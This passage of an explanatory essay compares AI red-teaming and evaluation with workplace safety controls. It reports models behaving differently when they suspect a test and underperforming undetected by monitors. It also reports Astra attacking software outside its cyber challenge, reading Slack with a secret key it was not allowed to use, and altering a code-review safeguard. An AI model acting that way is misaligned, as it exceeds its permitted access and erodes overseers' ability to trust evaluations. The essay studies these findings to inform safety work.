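Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol on these tasks. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. The improvement therefore isn't explained by test awareness that the models wrote down, but it could still be explained by awareness they didn't write down. Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 models is "significant, and not always verbalized".

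Models can also pick up clues about the answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim versions worked out that only one did, because a label in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason. OpenAI suggests treating results from a model that reasons about how it will be graded much like results from a model that saw the questions during training.

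Deliberate underperformance would be more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute searched over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that when researchers push Astra to underperform, it can do so without its monitors noticing, though this doesn't show that it tends to underperform.

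Suppose a model recognizes half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the other half. Its measured misbehavior rate is 1%. If real tasks are otherwise similar but rarely make it suspect a test, its rate in real use will be close to 2%. Running ten times as many of the same tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better, since a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely. The UK institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked software projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access.

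Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified the simulation's flaws. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes its targets are simulated, we can learn little from the results about how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. The institute is running more experiments to find out how much this belief affects what Astra does.

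### Why results go out of date

A small company's injury rate predicts future injuries poorly because it is based on too few cases, and more data would help. An attack success rate can be based on a thousand times as much data and still predict poorly, because attackers respond to the last fix. Once the company in register entry EA-014 blocks malicious links in email summaries, scammers may switch to phone numbers, and customers would keep losing money even though the count of malicious links had fallen to zero.

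A passed test can also go out of date when someone publishes a better attack. Each result should therefore include the test date, the attack tools used and the hours spent. A manager can then see, for example, that a safeguard withstood 40 hours of last year's attacks, which is more useful than knowing only that it passed.

Averages can mislead because attackers can choose the weakest point. Suppose a company tests ten categories of misuse and finds that nine take seven hours each to break and the tenth takes 10 minutes. The average is 6.3 hours, but an attacker who would accept any of the ten needs only 10 minutes. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, describes a similar pattern in *State of Jailbreaks*. Companies invest in protecting a few categories, and his team can break others in about 10 minutes. Even among the latest models, the time needed to break them varies by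 company from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Protecting against some categories of harm better than others can be a reasonable choice. Somebody who wants to make a weapon gains nothing from a jailbreak that produces insults, so a company may sensibly put most of its effort into preventing weapons jailbreaks. It should report the shortest time taken to break the safeguards in each severe category, instead of one average across them all.

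Publishing the details of a defense can also help attackers, though perhaps less than companies fear. Nasr and colleagues attacked one defense and succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of its design, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy helped a little, but most attacks succeeded despite it. Since the 19th century, security engineers have followed the principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A red team can apply this principle by giving its testers the design of every safeguard.

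Publicity may even be useful because, as Brown and Cox point out, credible evidence of strong defenses can deter attackers, which is impossible with a mechanical hazard such as a drive belt. A company could publish the results of a hard test to discourage attackers while keeping the working attacks secret.

### Workers also adapt

Workers respond to safety controls, even though workplace hazards may not. One concern is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously. Later research by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt use saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving. Risk compensation is therefore worth looking for, but it doesn't always cancel out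 the benefit of a control.

Workarounds are a more practical problem. A press operator might unbolt a guard to clear a jam, for example. A 2006 survey by Germany's accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines.

AI safeguards can produce workarounds too. If a company's approved assistant refuses too many ordinary requests, employees may paste customers' data into an unapproved one. The workplace remedy, which is to ask why people avoid the control and then make the safe way of working easier, should transfer well.

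Redesigning a safeguard so that people have no reason to bypass it works for machine operators but not for attackers. An operator who removes a guard wants to finish the job without getting hurt, and a hinged guard allows both. A thief seeking a fraudulent refund would be satisfied only by the refund, which is what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

### The same cycle in information security

Companies already use a similar management cycle against intelligent opponents. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, has the same overall structure as ISO 45001. If certification reduced breaches, that would be good evidence that the cycle can work when attackers adapt.

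Nobody seems to have shown convincingly that ISO/IEC 27001 certification reduces security breaches. American research has compared injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces, but no well-known study does the same for breaches. Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has looked more at why companies adopt the standard and how it affects their profits and productivity.

Breaches are also harder to count than injuries. Many American employers must keep injury logs under common rules, whereas companies have no equivalent log of breaches and may not notice some of them. Suppose a certified company suffers 10 breaches and detects 8, while an uncertified one suffers 20 and detects 5. The certified company would appear to have more breaches even though it had half as many.

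A more encouraging figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies five kinds of basic technical control, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The UK government says organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of the difference may be a selection effect. The figure also concerns particular controls, so it isn't evidence that audits and management reviews reduce breaches.

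The cycle probably helps most against attacks that are already public. The UK institute broke the weaker of the two systems it tested in 10 minutes with a known attack. A company that kept a register of known attacks and retested its safeguards against them could have caught that weakness. The seven-hour attack was new, so no register would have listed it.

### Failures without an attacker

Many AI failures involve no adversary. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it without permission to read Slack messages. In another case, it changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

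Rates work fairly well for this kind of failure because ordinary users don't change their requests to get around the last fix. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 0.09%. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, with an interval of about 0.11% to 0.17%. The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement on these tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures would be less reliable for customers whose work differs from that of OpenAI's staff.

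Ordinary rules can also help here. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and many opportunities for mistakes. Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced this to 8.0%. For Astra, the same policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy is an administrative control, which ranks low in the hierarchy of controls, but it was useful because nobody was trying to talk the model out of following it.

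### Attackers with limited budgets

The thief in the ten-route example could keep trying without penalty. If the shop instead has a 20% chance of noticing each failed try and permanently shutting the thief out, the thief succeeds only 45% of the time. If that chance is 50%, the thief succeeds 20% of the time. The shop has the same open weakness in each case, so monitoring can reduce the risk as much as another fix. This depends on keeping the thief out, because a thief who can keep opening new accounts will eventually succeed.

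Even if the shop's monitoring fails, the cost of an attack can deter attackers. Six hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $1,200, far more than a single $40 refund is worth. But a universal jailbreak can be reused. If 1,000 people share it, the cost falls to $1.20 each, and most of them need no expertise. A red team should therefore estimate both the effort to discover an attack and the effort to copy it.

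Delay can be valuable even when attackers will eventually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to develop over time, so safeguards on today's leading models won't block access to those abilities forever. Strong safeguards can still create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability that criminals can't yet easily use. If that buffer lasts a year, software companies have a year to use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.
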